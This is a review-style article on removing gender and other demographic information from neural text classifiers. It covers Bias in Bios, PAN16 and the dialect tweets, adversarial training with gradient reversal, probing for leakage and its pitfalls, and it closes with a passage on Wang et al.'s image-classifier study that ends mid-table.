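# Removing gender information from neural text classifiers: the adversarial approach of Wang et al. (2019) and later methods

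## What it means for a text classifier to hold gender information

An occupation classifier is a program that predicts a person's occupation from a short biography. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) trained several such programs on English biographies from the web. They explain the task with an invented nurse, Nancy Lee, whose biography mentions her degree from Lehigh University and her experience in weight loss surgery and patient support. The program receives the biography without its opening sentence, which states her occupation, and predicts the occupation from the rest. "Patient support" is a useful clue. "Nancy" and "she" are also clues because most nurses are women, and a program that learns from examples will tend to use them.

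This becomes a problem when someone acts on the predictions. A recruiter who searches for surgeons will miss a female surgeon the program has labeled a physician. Researchers have therefore tried to remove gender information from text classifiers, which means changing a classifier so that it still does its job but no longer uses the gender of the text's author or the person it describes.

A neural text classifier has two parts. The encoder turns the text into a list of numbers, the representation, which often has several hundred entries (768 in the standard version of the language model BERT). A small classifier on top turns those numbers into a prediction. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, write this as f(x) = c(h(x)), where x is the text, h the encoder and c the classifier on top. The main task is the prediction the user wants,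 here the occupation. Gender is a protected attribute, a personal characteristic on which the decision should not depend. The classifier on top receives only the representation, so it cannot use anything missing from it. Many removal methods therefore work on the representation.

To find out whether a representation contains gender information, researchers train a probe, which Elazar and Goldberg call an attacker and other papers call a diagnostic classifier. They freeze the trained encoder, run it over texts for which they know the gender, and train a new classifier to predict gender from its representations. The probe's accuracy on unseen texts is called the leakage. If men and women are equally common, guessing gives 50%, so a clearly higher accuracy means gender has leaked. A probe's failure is weaker evidence than its success, because a more powerful probe might find gender information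 that a weak one missed.

Leakage differs from the amount of gender information in the text. Elazar and Goldberg trained one network to predict a writer's gender directly from tweets, and it reached 67.7% accuracy. They trained another to predict whether a tweet mentions a second user, a task with no obvious link to gender. A probe trained to predict gender from the second network's representations reached 60.1%, so the encoder had kept some of the gender information in the tweets and lost some.

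One way to remove the rest is to train the encoder against an adversary, a second classifier that tries to predict gender from the representation during training. Text researchers often cite Wang et al. (2019) for this approach, although that study worked on images and did not use weight masks, which switch off individual weights of a model. They cite it because adversarial training acts on a representation, so it can also be applied to text. For example, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021) name it in *Balancing out Bias* as one of the sources of their adversarial baseline for tweets and biographies, and note that its work on balancing data was done in a "vision context".

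### Why deleting names and pronouns is not enough

A simpler remedy is to delete the words that state a person's gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted the first name and eleven words such as "she", "his" and "mr" from every biography. They then sampled 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of the 21 occupations with enough people of each gender, and trained new classifiers to predict gender. Knowing the occupation could not help, because every occupation was half male and half female. A simple model that uses only which words occur reached 65.5% accuracy, and a recurrent neural network, which processes the words in order, reached 68.2%.

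The network relied most on the words "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". So much of the vocabulary correlates with gender that De-Arteaga and colleagues judged it infeasible to delete every such word. Deleting names and pronouns also made an occupation classifier give the word "women" more weight in every occupation.

Newer models recover far more gender information. In *TaCo*, which presents their own removal method, Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues (2023) replaced first names in the same biographies with "Sam" and used a dictionary to replace other gendered words. RoBERTa, a language model already trained on a very large body of text, predicted gender with 99% accuracy from the original biographies and 90% from the neutral ones. The 90% is not directly comparable with the 68.2% above, because Jourdan and colleagues kept the natural mix of occupations, and someone who knew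 only the occupation would guess the gender correctly 62% of the time. Some of the remaining signal may come from missed names, since no list of first names is complete, but these probably don't explain the whole 28-point gap between 62% and 90%.

A study of hospital notes shows how easily one can overlook such a signal. In *Interpretable bias mitigation for textual data*, Minot, Cheney and colleagues (2021) deleted 20 hand-picked gendered words and trained BERT to predict the patient's gender. They scored it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for chance. After one pass through the training data, the score was 0.94 with the words in place and −0.06 without them. After ten passes, the score without them had risen to 0.88. For Clinical BERT, a version adapted to hospital notes, it rose only to 0.56.

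On a larger collection of notes, the same researchers ranked words by how much their use differed between notes on men and notes on women, then deleted the highest-ranked words first. Removing the first 268 lowered the score from above 0.9 to about 0.2. It reached zero only when they had deleted the words behind roughly 80% of the measured difference, and by then many notes were drastically shorter. Until that point, a classifier could still recognise six of the ten illnesses they examined about as well as before. So deletion can work if enough text is removed, at least where the main task depends on a specialised vocabulary, but some of the deleted words, such as "hysterectomy", carry medical information.

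The men and women in all these texts may have led different lives or had different illnesses. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) ruled out such differences in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*. They had language models write German résumés from 30 anonymous job profiles and combined each profile with 40 names, so that the same qualifications appeared under male and female names. They then removed the names and contact details and neutralised gendered job titles, turning "Beraterin" (female consultant) into "Berater". A simple word-frequency classifier could still distinguish male from female résumés with 82.5% accuracy for those written by ChatGPT, 87.7% for Gemini and 67% for the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3. For ChatGPT's résumés, it needed about five words on average. The most reliable word was "Fachkraft", a formally neutral term for a specialist, which the models used more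 for women. Leininger and colleagues add that recoverable gender is a precondition for biased screening but does not prove that an employer discriminates.

The signal can be weaker. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026) reports 63% accuracy in predicting applicants' gender from letters to a medical residency programme after the researchers changed all names and pronouns to female ones, and 60% after they also masked the words that revealed gender.

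### Three datasets and their labels

Most experiments on removal use the same few collections of text, and each collection got its labels in a different way.

De-Arteaga and colleagues built the Bias in Bios dataset by searching web crawls from 2014 to 2018 for lines that begin with a name followed by "is a" and a job title. They found 397,340 biographies in 28 occupations, from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers. They used the job title as the occupation label and the pronouns as the gender label. Since people often write their own biographies in the third person, De-Arteaga and colleagues regard the gender as likely self-identified, though they cannot be sure who wrote each text.

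PAN16 consists of tweets by 436 people, up to 1,000 from each. Annotators looked up each person's LinkedIn profile and judged gender from the name and photograph, discarding unclear cases. They took age from the date of birth or the year the person began a degree. Elazar and Goldberg sorted the ages into 18 to 34 and 35 or over. Their main task was to predict whether a tweet mentioned another user. This needed no manual labelling, because they could record whether each tweet contained a mention and then delete the user's name from it.

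The dialect tweets come from *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (Blodgett, Green and O'Connor, 2016). It matched 59.2 million geolocated tweets, sent by American users in 2013, to the racial make-up of the census areas they came from, which typically have 600 to 3,000 residents. A statistical model used these figures and the words of the tweets to estimate how closely each tweet resembles the language of black, white, Hispanic or Asian neighbourhoods. Elazar and Goldberg kept the tweets that the model assigned to African-American English or Standard American English with more than 80% confidence, and used the two dialects as stand-ins for black and white authors. The main task is to predict sentiment, which Elazar and Goldberg labelled using happy and sad emojis that they then deleted from the tweets.

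This label is only a rough proxy for race. Blodgett and colleagues themselves point out that not all African-Americans speak the dialect and that not all its speakers are African-American. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2021) are more confident, arguing in *The Authors Matter* that the model can be accurate because race and place of residence are closely linked. But the model also used the wording of the tweets to assign the labels, so a classifier that predicts the label from the wording is partly recovering information the model used. Elazar and Goldberg accordingly call the data an extreme case. High leakage on these tweets is better evidence that a classifier holds information about dialect than that it holds information about race.

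Both collections label gender only as male or female, so a biography that uses "they" fits neither label. In PAN16, annotators assigned the labels by looking at photographs, so a label may not match how the person identifies. De-Arteaga and colleagues write that the binary model "erases people who do not fit within its assumptions". Elazar and Goldberg defend it as a useful approximation because, they argue, many real decisions still follow the two categories. The methods could often handle more than two groups, but researchers lack the data to test them on.

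### Hidden gender, independent predictions and equal errors

Someone who removes gender information may want any of three things: a representation from which no probe can predict gender, predictions that do not depend on gender, or a classifier that makes mistakes equally often for men and women. These aims can conflict, and a method that achieves one may miss another.

Hiding gender completely lowers accuracy on the main task when the two are related. Jourdan and colleagues illustrate this with their 62% figure. If a representation allowed perfect prediction of occupation, a probe could use the occupation to predict gender correctly at least 62% of the time. Any method that pushes the probe below that level must therefore lose some accuracy on occupations.

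For errors, the usual measure is the true-positive-rate gap. The true-positive rate is the share of people in an occupation whom the classifier correctly assigns to it, and the gap is the difference between the two genders:

Gap = P(Ŷ = y | women, Y = y) − P(Ŷ = y | men, Y = y)

Here Y is the real occupation and Ŷ the predicted one. The simplest classifier in *Bias in Bios*, with names and pronouns left in, correctly classified 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones, a gap of −16.5 points. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but 11.6% of those classified correctly, so a recruiter who relied on the classifier would see a profession more male than it is. Deleting names and pronouns narrowed the gaps with almost no loss of accuracy, but for some occupations they stayed large. There is one gap for each of the 28 occupations, and later papers, including Han and colleagues',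 usually combine them into a single figure by taking their root mean square.

Demographic parity is the usual measure of whether predictions depend on gender. It requires that the classifier make each prediction equally often for both groups:

P(Ŷ = y | women) = P(Ŷ = y | men)

Jourdan, Kaninku and colleagues (2023), in *How Optimal Transport Can Tackle Gender Biases in Multi-Class Neural-Network Classifiers*, explain that the true-positive-rate gap covers only the people who actually belong to the class, while parity measures cover everyone. For a bank loan, a parity measure would compare the share of men who get the loan with the share of women who do.

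A classifier can achieve parity without equal true-positive rates, or the reverse. Suppose that 20 of 100 women and 60 of 100 men are surgeons. A classifier that makes no errors has no true-positive-rate gap, but it labels 20% of the women and 60% of the men as surgeons, so it misses parity by 40 percentage points. In a second example, women and men each wrote 100 tweets, 50 happy and 50 sad. A classifier labels as happy 45 of the men's happy tweets and 5 of their sad ones, and 35 of the women's happy tweets and 15 of their sad ones. It labels 50 tweets in each group as happy, so parity holds, but it recognises 90% of the men's happy tweets and only 70% of the women's.

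In practice the two are often correlated. Liu and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether a tweet mentioned another user, using PAN16 data arranged so that most of the men's tweets did and most of the women's did not. On the test set, it predicted a mention for 55.4% of the men's tweets and 44.6% of the women's. Among tweets that did contain a mention, it correctly identified 86.9% of the men's and 77% of the women's.

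A representation that contains no gender information guarantees parity, because the prediction depends only on the representation. Parity does not guarantee that the representation lacks gender information, since the classifier on top may not use it. Using gender also does not always lead to unequal errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that their network still attended to the word "women" in occupations with little or no gap.

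Hiding gender does not guarantee equal error rates, even on balanced data, although Elazar and Goldberg argue in an appendix that it does. The happy and sad tweets are a counterexample. If the representation is a single number that is 1 for the 50 tweets in each group that the classifier calls happy and 0 for the others, no probe can recover gender from it, but the true-positive rates still differ by 20 points. The proof shows only that the true-positive and false-positive rates have the same sum in both groups. In this example the sum is 1, from 0.9 + 0.1 for men and 0.7 + 0.3 for women.

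## Training against an adversary on tweets: Elazar and Goldberg (2018)

In adversarial training, the main classifier c and the adversary adv both receive the representation h(x). The adversary learns to predict the protected attribute z, while the encoder learns to produce representations on which the adversary fails. Elazar and Goldberg write this as two goals:

Adversary: minimise L(adv(h(x)), z)

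Encoder and main classifier: minimise L(c(h(x)), y) − L(adv(h(x)), z)

L is the loss, a number that grows as predictions get worse, and y is the label for the main task. The adversary lowers its loss by predicting gender better. The encoder can lower its total loss by making y easier to predict or by raising the adversary's loss, and these two goals may conflict.

### Gradient reversal

A neural network learns by gradient descent. For each weight, the gradient measures how much the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. The training program moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It computes the gradients by backpropagation, working from the output back towards the input.

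Ordinary gradient descent lowers one loss for the whole network, but here the encoder has to raise a loss that the adversary lowers. A gradient-reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary makes this possible. The layer has no weights of its own. One training step runs as follows:

1. The encoder turns a batch of tweets into representations.
2. The main classifier makes its predictions from them. The same representations pass unchanged through the reversal layer to the adversary, which predicts gender.
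3. The program adds the two losses and works backwards. The adversary's weights receive their normal gradient, so the adversary improves.
4. At the reversal layer, the program multiplies the adversary's gradient by −λ before passing it on to the encoder. The gradient from the main task reaches the encoder unaltered.

Each encoder weight θ therefore changes according to

θ ← θ − μ (∂L_main/∂θ − λ ∂L_adv/∂θ)

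where μ is the step size. Suppose that raising a weight slightly would help both classifiers, with a gradient of −0.1 for the main task and −0.3 for the adversary. If λ is 1, the bracket equals −0.1 + 0.3 = 0.2, so the weight falls and the main task suffers. If λ is 0.2, the bracket equals −0.04, and the weight rises despite helping the adversary.

The layer comes from Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*. Domain adaptation means training a classifier on one kind of data, such as labeled synthetic images, for use on another, such as unlabeled real photographs. Their adversary was trained to distinguish the two kinds, and the encoder learned features that looked alike in both. Ganin and Lempitsky wanted better accuracy on the second kind of data, so it mattered little whether another classifier could still tell the two apart. A longer version,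 *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), multiplies the gradient by −1 and moves λ to the adversary's loss. The encoder receives the same gradient, but λ also scales the adversary's learning.

Shortly before Elazar and Goldberg, Li, Baldwin and Cohn (2018), in *Towards Robust and Privacy-preserving Text Representations*, used gradient reversal to hide the sex, age and location of TrustPilot reviewers in a model that predicted their ratings. Adversarial training lowered the adversary's accuracy at predicting sex on test reviews from 66.9% to 62.9%, where always guessing the more common sex would have given 62.3%. For location, accuracy fell from 53.4% to 22.1%, with chance at 20%. The rating predictions were about as good as before. In a second task, labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on, accuracy rose by about one point for both sexes.

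Li and colleagues concluded that their representations hid much of the writers' personal information. Elazar and Goldberg objected that Li's group had based this conclusion on the adversary's own accuracy and had not trained a new classifier on the finished representations.

### The results on tweets

Elazar and Goldberg used a small recurrent network with 300 units as the encoder, and gave the main classifier and the adversary one hidden layer each. They trained the model on about 160,000 tweets in which both the main-task labels and the protected labels were evenly split, so guessing gave 50% accuracy on either. They then trained a probe with the same design as the adversary on the same training tweets, and scored both the probe and the adversary on the same 10,000 development tweets.

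| Dataset | Main task | Protected attribute | Task accuracy, without → with adversary | Leakage, without → with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAN16 | Mention | Gender | 77.5% → 75.6% | 60.1% → 58.5% |
| PAN16 | Mention | Age | 74.7% → 72.5% | 59.4% → 57.3% |
| Dialect tweets | Sentiment | Race | 67.4% → 64.7% | 64.5% → 56.0% |
| Dialect tweets | Mention | Race | 81.2% → 81.5% | 71.5% → 63.1% |

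For gender, adversarial training lowered task accuracy by 1.9 points and leakage by only 1.6. Yet the adversary's accuracy ended within about half a point of 50%, so someone who looked only at the training curves would have concluded that gender was gone. For sentiment and race, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0% after 50 passes through the data, while the probe reached 56.0%. On 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, a probe reached 59.7%.

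The encoder leaked gender and race even on the tweets it was trained on, so overfitting alone does not explain the leakage. Elazar and Goldberg trained probes on 90% of those tweets and scored them on the remaining 10%. In the mention task, leakage was still 58.1% for gender and 64.3% for race.

Elazar and Goldberg also looked for the source of the leak. Their encoder has word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, and a recurrent part, which combines those lists in order. They swapped these parts between a leaky encoder, trained without an adversary, and the best of their guarded ones. Leakage for race was 59.3% with leaky embeddings and a guarded recurrent part, and 67.8% with guarded embeddings and a leaky recurrent part, so most of the leak came from how the network combined words.

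The embeddings still contributed, perhaps through rare words. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the adversarial training ten times and found 776 tweets that at least nine of the ten probes classified correctly. Some contained telling spellings such as "Naw" and "Bestfrand". Words were significantly rarer in tweets on which the probes consistently agreed than in tweets that split the probes evenly. The encoder has few opportunities to unlearn a rare word's association with one group.

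Elazar and Goldberg also tested a harder case by skewing the training tweets so that sentiment and race went together 80% of the time. Without an adversary, leakage rose to 73.5%, measured by a probe trained on balanced data. Adversarial training reduced it to 60.6%.

### Why an adversary at chance proves little

The adversary's accuracy measures how well one classifier predicts gender while the encoder keeps changing. Suppose one number in the representation is +1 for women and −1 for men. The adversary learns that a positive number means a woman. The reversed gradient then pushes the encoder to swap the signs, which makes the adversary wrong about everyone. The adversary learns the new rule, and the encoder may swap the signs again. The adversary's average accuracy over training could be close to 50%, even though the number always reveals gender perfectly. Once the researchers freeze the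 encoder, the signs stop changing, so a new probe has to learn the rule only once.

Elazar and Goldberg called the gap surprising and did not establish its cause, so this is only one way it can arise. The adversary may also learn too slowly or settle on a poor solution. Ganin and Lempitsky had already stated that the adversary's loss measures how different two sets of representations are only if the adversary is optimal for distinguishing them. Training does not guarantee an optimal adversary.

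Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, found a further problem when the main task and the protected attribute are correlated. They analysed a frozen representation with separate features for the main task and the protected attribute, for example occupation and gender, followed by one trainable linear layer. A clean layer would pass on only the occupation features. They proved that, under certain conditions, another layer exists that mixes in some gender information, gives the adversary the same accuracy and separates the occupations by a wider margin. Because training favours wider margins, it can produce the mixed layer instead of the clean one. One of the conditions is that the examples closest to the boundary between two occupations have the gender correlated with their occupation.

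They then tested adversarial training with RoBERTa on PAN16 and the dialect tweets, without these simplifying assumptions. Their measure was accuracy on the minority of tweets that break the correlation between main task and attribute, because a classifier that relies on gender or race will do badly there. They compared this accuracy, A, with the accuracy A* of a classifier trained on only one group, which has no reason to use the attribute:

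Spuriousness = |1 − A/A*|

Adversarial training did not significantly lower this score on either dataset.

Kumar and colleagues also disagree with Elazar and Goldberg about what a probe's success means. A successful probe shows that gender information is available in the representation, but the main classifier may not use it to make predictions.

### The retest on new authors and new kinds of text

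Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, asked whether the probes had detected gender and age at all. If the women among PAN16's 436 authors happen to tweet about one television series more than the men do, a probe can use the series to predict gender, but that rule will fail on other people. Elazar was a co-author, and the team used the original code.

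They first set aside 10,000 PAN16 tweets by people who did not appear in the training data. The probe predicted gender correctly for 56.8% of these tweets without adversarial training and 53.7% with it. For age, the figures were 67.9% and 53.5%. All four were significantly above chance, so some of the signal carried over to new authors from the same collection.

Most of the leakage disappeared when Barrett and colleagues applied the PAN16 gender probes to two other sets of tweets and to blogs, hotel reviews and other social media posts. Accuracy was between 48.3% and 52.6%, with or without adversarial training. The age probes' accuracy was also close to 50%, except on blogs, where the probe for the adversarially trained encoder reached 55.1%.

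Barrett and colleagues found a similar result in a small study with people. They took ten of the tweets whose writers' gender the probes had predicted most confidently, and asked 28 people to guess the gender on a scale from 1 (certainly a man) to 9 (certainly a woman). In the set chosen without adversarial training, the average guess was 4.68 for the men's tweets and 5.69 for the women's, and the difference was not statistically significant.

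Barrett and colleagues conclude that the biases in the original study "seem restricted to their particular data sample" and would not affect decisions on new texts. Their evidence supports the first claim well for gender and age, but it is not enough to establish the second. They applied probes trained on PAN16 to the new texts but did not train new probes on those texts. An encoder might represent gender differently in blogs than in tweets, and a probe trained on PAN16 would miss it.

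The retest does not show that adversarial training works, because the probes for the ordinary encoder also failed to transfer. On most of the new texts there was hardly any measurable leakage for an adversary to remove. Barrett and colleagues call their results "orthogonal" to Elazar and Goldberg's main finding, that adversarial training does not always remove the attribute. They also did not retest race, for which the original study had found the larger effects. The retest does imply that a probe should be tested on people it has not seen in training, and preferably on other collections of text.

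### Larger and more numerous adversaries

An encoder may fool an adversary that is too weak, so Elazar and Goldberg tried strengthening the adversary. They enlarged its hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000, raised λ, and trained the encoder against several adversaries at once. They started these adversaries from different random weights, hoping that each would detect different traces of the attribute, and added up their losses.

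For gender on PAN16, an adversary with 8,000 units lowered leakage from 58.5% to 55.4%, and an ensemble of five lowered it to 54.1%, with task accuracy at 74.3%. For race in the sentiment task, none of the larger adversaries did better than the original one. Leakage there was 56.0% with a single adversary, 57.4% with an ensemble of two, and 54.8% with an ensemble of five. On the skewed tweets, larger adversaries increased leakage from 60.6% to between 63.8% and 69.4%.

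No setting was best in every case, and the strongest ones kept the main classifier from learning. With λ at 5, the sentiment classifier never rose above 50% accuracy, and the same happened to the main task with ten adversaries. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) had similar trouble with their own method in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, calling it "hard to get right and often touchy".

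An ensemble also wastes effort if its members all learn the same thing. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, cite Wang et al. (2019), alongside Elazar and Goldberg, for the finding that much protected information survives adversarial training. Their remedy is a penalty on similarity between adversaries:

L_diff = λ_diff Σ ‖h_iᵀ h_j‖², summed over all pairs of different adversaries

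Here h_i contains the hidden-layer outputs of adversary i. The penalty is zero when the outputs of each pair of adversaries are orthogonal, meaning they have no direction in common. Each adversary must then predict the attribute in a different way.

They tested this with three adversaries on the dialect tweets, using DeepMoji, a network trained on 1.2 billion tweets to predict emojis, as a fixed encoder with two trainable layers on top. The training tweets had the 80% skew, but the test tweets were balanced. Results are averages over ten runs:

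| Training | Sentiment accuracy | True-positive-rate gap | Leakage from the last hidden layer | Leakage from the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 71.6% | 31.8 points | 85.6% | 70.1% |
| One adversary | 74.3% | 13.0 points | 84.3% | 61.5% |
| Three ordinary adversaries | 74.1% | 12.0 points | 85.3% | 63.2% |
| Three diverse adversaries | 74.5% | 8.4 points | 84.5% | 61.1% |

Diverse adversaries gave the smallest gap, and the results varied less between runs than with ordinary adversaries. Accuracy also rose, probably because relying on dialect helps on skewed training data and hurts on balanced test data. The classifier's errors had become much fairer, but a linear probe could still predict race from the hidden layer 84.5% of the time, almost as often as before. Han and colleagues blame this partly on the fixed encoder and write that none of the methods they tried offers meaningful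 privacy.

### Adversarial Scrubber

Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification*, combined a stronger encoder with a different training signal. In their system, Adversarial Scrubber, BERT encodes the text, and a two-layer network, the scrubber, turns the encoding into a new representation u. A main classifier and an adversary both take u as input.

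Training alternates between two steps. The program first updates the adversary so that it predicts the attribute better. It then updates the other three parts to minimise

L_main − λ₁ H(d(u)) + λ₂ δ(d(u))

where d(u) is the adversary's set of predicted probabilities. H is their entropy, which is highest when the adversary gives every group the same probability. The δ term is the probability the adversary gives to the correct group.

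The entropy term rewards uncertainty in the adversary, whereas plain gradient reversal rewards its errors. An adversary that is reliably wrong still reveals the attribute, as Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues observed with the δ term. With only two groups, the scrubber learned to make the adversary predict the opposite group, and a new probe could recover the attribute. They therefore used the δ term only on the one dataset with three gender labels.

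They also offer a proof that the system converges without leaking. They assume that training converges and that the adversary's loss is convex in its weights, so it has no false minima. They then compare the final state with one in which u contains no information about the attribute and the adversary always predicts the most common group. They conclude that the final adversary does no better than this uninformed one. If the adversary is also the best possible classifier, u leaks nothing about the attribute.

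That last condition rules out by assumption the problem Elazar and Goldberg had found, where the adversary performs worse than a new probe. Another doubtful step is the assumption that the final encoder and scrubber make the adversary's loss at least as high as any other encoder and scrubber would. They also minimise the main-task loss, which can favour keeping some gender information when gender and the task are correlated.

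The experiments provide better evidence. Besides a probe's score, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues report a description length, which measures how hard the attribute is to extract. They train a probe on 0.1% of the examples and use it to predict the labels of the next 0.1%. They then retrain it on the first 0.2%, predict the labels up to 0.4%, and keep doubling until they reach the end of the data. A label takes more bits to encode when the probe gave the correct answer a lower probability, and the description length is the total number of bits. If two probes end with equal accuracy, the one that needed more examples to get there has the higher total.

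They tested eight datasets, five of them dialogue collections in which the protected attribute was the gender of the person under discussion. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of a class's members that a classifier finds with how often it is right when it predicts that class. "Before" is BERT trained on the main task without an adversary, and "after" is the scrubber's output.

| Dataset and attribute | Random guessing | Probe, before → after | Main task, before → after |
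|---|---|---|---|
| Funpedia, gender | 33.3 | 51.0 → 29.8 | 92.8 → 90.2 |
| Wizard, gender | 50 | 67.4 → 54.7 | 85.1 → 93.2 |
| ConvAI2, gender | 50 | 72.8 → 56.0 | 95.6 → 95.3 |
| LIGHT, gender | 50 | 75.3 → 52.8 | 91.4 → 92.3 |
| OpenSub, gender | 50 | 70.2 → 40.7 | 97.5 → 96.9 |
| Bias in Bios, gender | 50 | 62.3 → 57.1 | 99.9 → 99.9 |
| Dialect tweets, race | 50 | 81.7 → 58.2 | 76.9 → 72.9 |
| PAN16, gender | 50 | 68.6 → 48.6 | 89.7 → 89.7 |
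| PAN16, age | 50 | 59.0 → 50.5 | 89.3 → 89.2 |

For gender on PAN16, this is a clear advance on the 2018 ensemble. Leakage was 0.8 points from chance, compared with 4.1 for the ensemble, and task accuracy was about 15 points higher, though much of that gain comes from BERT. Race was harder to remove, and a probe still predicted it 8.2 points better than chance, compared with 4.8 for the ensemble, but leakage from BERT had also started much higher.

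The results on biographies are weaker evidence about the adversary than they appear in the table. The probe scored 99.2 on BERT before any training on occupations, and ordinary training alone lowered this to 62.3. The scrubber then lowered it only to 57.1 and barely changed the description length, from 448.9 to 449.5. The F1 score of 99.9 for 28 occupations is also so high that the job titles may have been left in the texts.

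The protection applies only to the scrubber's output. On PAN16, the probe scored 62.3 for gender when given the BERT representation that the same trained system passes to the scrubber, so storing that representation also stores gender information.

### Tests from 2026

Researchers still use gradient reversal on text, now with much larger encoders. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, trained networks to score 24,000 synthetic job applicants. One of nine pretrained language models turned each applicant's short biography into a representation. The training scores were deliberately biased by gender. The dataset also contains unbiased scores, so they could take the 100 best applicants by those scores and check what share of the men and what share of the women in that group reached the network's top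 100.

With the original biographies, adversarial training narrowed the difference between the two shares for all nine language models. For RoBERTa it fell from 54.5 to 21.2 points, but for BERT only from 52.6 to 48.6. Deleting names, pronouns and titles without using an adversary worked better, reducing the difference to between 9 and 21 points. Adversarial training on the cleaned biographies then narrowed it further for five models and widened it for four. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys trained no new gender probe after the adversarial training, so their results cover the ranking of applicants but not whether the representations still contain gender information.

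Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, trained new probes. They adapted Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, to summarise hospital stays, and used gradient reversal to hide the patient's recorded race. The five groups were equally large, so chance accuracy was 20%. The adversary used only the representation the model computes at the last token (word or word fragment) of its input.

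After 1,200 training steps, a linear probe on this representation scored 20.3% and a nonlinear one 20.6%. The same model trained for 2,000 steps without adversarial pressure had scored 23.0% and 21.9%, so there had been little to remove. By step 2,000 of adversarial training, both scores had risen to almost 23%, and a larger λ made the summaries much worse without bringing the linear probe's score below that level. Liu, Qu and colleagues therefore recommend saving several versions during training and using a probe on separate validation data to choose one.

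They also probed the average of the model's representations over all input tokens, which a hospital might store to search its records. A linear probe predicted race from this average with about 32% accuracy, even in the version that had passed the last-token test. When they trained an adversary directly on the average, the least leaky version still allowed 30.8% accuracy on the validation data.

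## Removing gender from image classifiers: Wang et al. (2019)

In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2019) applied adversarial training to classifiers that name the objects or actions in photographs. They extended Elazar and Goldberg's idea of leakage to measure how much more a classifier's predictions reveal about gender than its accuracy alone would explain.

Wang and colleagues used two collections of photographs of people. COCO has labels for 80 kinds of object, and one image can contain several of them. In imSitu, each image has a single verb, such as "cooking". They took the gender labels from COCO's captions and from imSitu's annotations of who performs the action. Images of men made up 71% of the 22,826 training images in COCO and 58% of the 24,301 in imSitu. The classifier was ResNet-50, a widely used image network already trained to recognise objects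 in another large collection.

Zhao and others had shown in 2017 that such classifiers can exaggerate a pattern in their training data. In imSitu, women appear cooking twice as often as men, but trained models predicted cooking three times as often for women as for men. Those models had to predict gender as well as the action. Wang and colleagues asked whether models also exaggerate such patterns when they predict only objects or actions.

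### Dataset leakage, model leakage and bias amplification

A list of the objects in a photograph gives some clue to the gender of the person in it. In COCO, for example, images with plates show more women than men. Dataset leakage is the accuracy of a probe that sees only the correct labels:

λ_D = (1/N) Σ 1[f(Y_i) = g_i]

N is the number of images, Y_i the correct labels for image i, g_i the person's gender and f the probe. The bracket counts 1 when the probe is right and 0 when it is wrong. Model leakage is the accuracy of a separate probe, f′, that sees the classifier's predictions Ŷ_i:

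λ_M = (1/N) Σ 1[f′(Ŷ_i) = g_i]

Wang and colleagues trained and tested the probes on equal numbers of men and women, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. On COCO, dataset leakage was 67.72% and model leakage was 70.46%.

The difference of 2.74 points understates the problem because the classifier makes many mistakes. A classifier that misses half the plates gives the probe fewer clues than the correct labels do, so without any bias it should leak less than they do. Wang and colleagues therefore flipped correct labels at random until they were only as accurate as the classifier's predictions. They measured accuracy by the F1 score, which drops for both missed and wrongly predicted labels. If r(Y_i, a) stands for labels degraded to an F1 score of a, the adjusted dataset leakage is

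λ_D(a) = (1/N) Σ 1[f(r(Y_i, a)) = g_i]

and bias amplification is

Δ = λ_M(a) − λ_D(a)

The COCO classifier had an F1 score of 53.75%, and its predictions leaked 70.46%. Correct labels degraded to the same F1 score leaked 60.53%, so the classifier amplified leakage by 9.93 points. On imSitu, the predictions leaked 76.93% and the degraded labels 56.46%, an amplification of 20.47 points. Amplification was higher in models that also had to predict gender, at 12.85 points on COCO and 21.85 points on imSitu.

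Part of these differences may arise because the probe for model leakage received more information than the probe for dataset leakage. The first received the classifier's raw scores, one number per object or action, while the second received only yes-or-no labels. A slightly raised score for "handbag" could hint at a woman even if the classifier does not report a handbag. The difference in inputs makes the size of Δ uncertain, but it matters less when comparing two classifiers, since both supply raw scores.

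Wang and colleagues found that the choice of probe had little effect on measured leakage. They varied the probe's depth from one layer to four and cut its training data to a quarter, and leakage on COCO stayed between 68.5% and 71.0%. They treat all their leakage figures as lower bounds.

### Why balancing the data was not enough

If classifiers exaggerate an imbalance, removing the imbalance might seem to solve the problem. Wang and colleagues discarded images until, for every label y, the ratio of men to women lay within a chosen limit α:

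1/α < (men with label y) / (women with label y) < α

Balancing imSitu was easy because each image has one verb. COCO images contain several objects, so removing an image to balance one object can unbalance another. Wang and colleagues got no closer than a ratio of 1.08 on COCO.

| Training data | Men / women | Dataset leakage | Same, at the model's F1 | Model leakage | Amplification | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
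| COCO, all | 16,225 / 6,601 | 67.72% | 60.53% | 70.46% | 9.93 | 53.75 |
| COCO, α = 3 | 10,876 / 6,598 | 62.00% | 57.50% | 67.78% | 10.28 | 52.60 |
| COCO, α = 2 | 8,885 / 6,588 | 56.77% | 54.72% | 64.45% | 9.73 | 51.95 |
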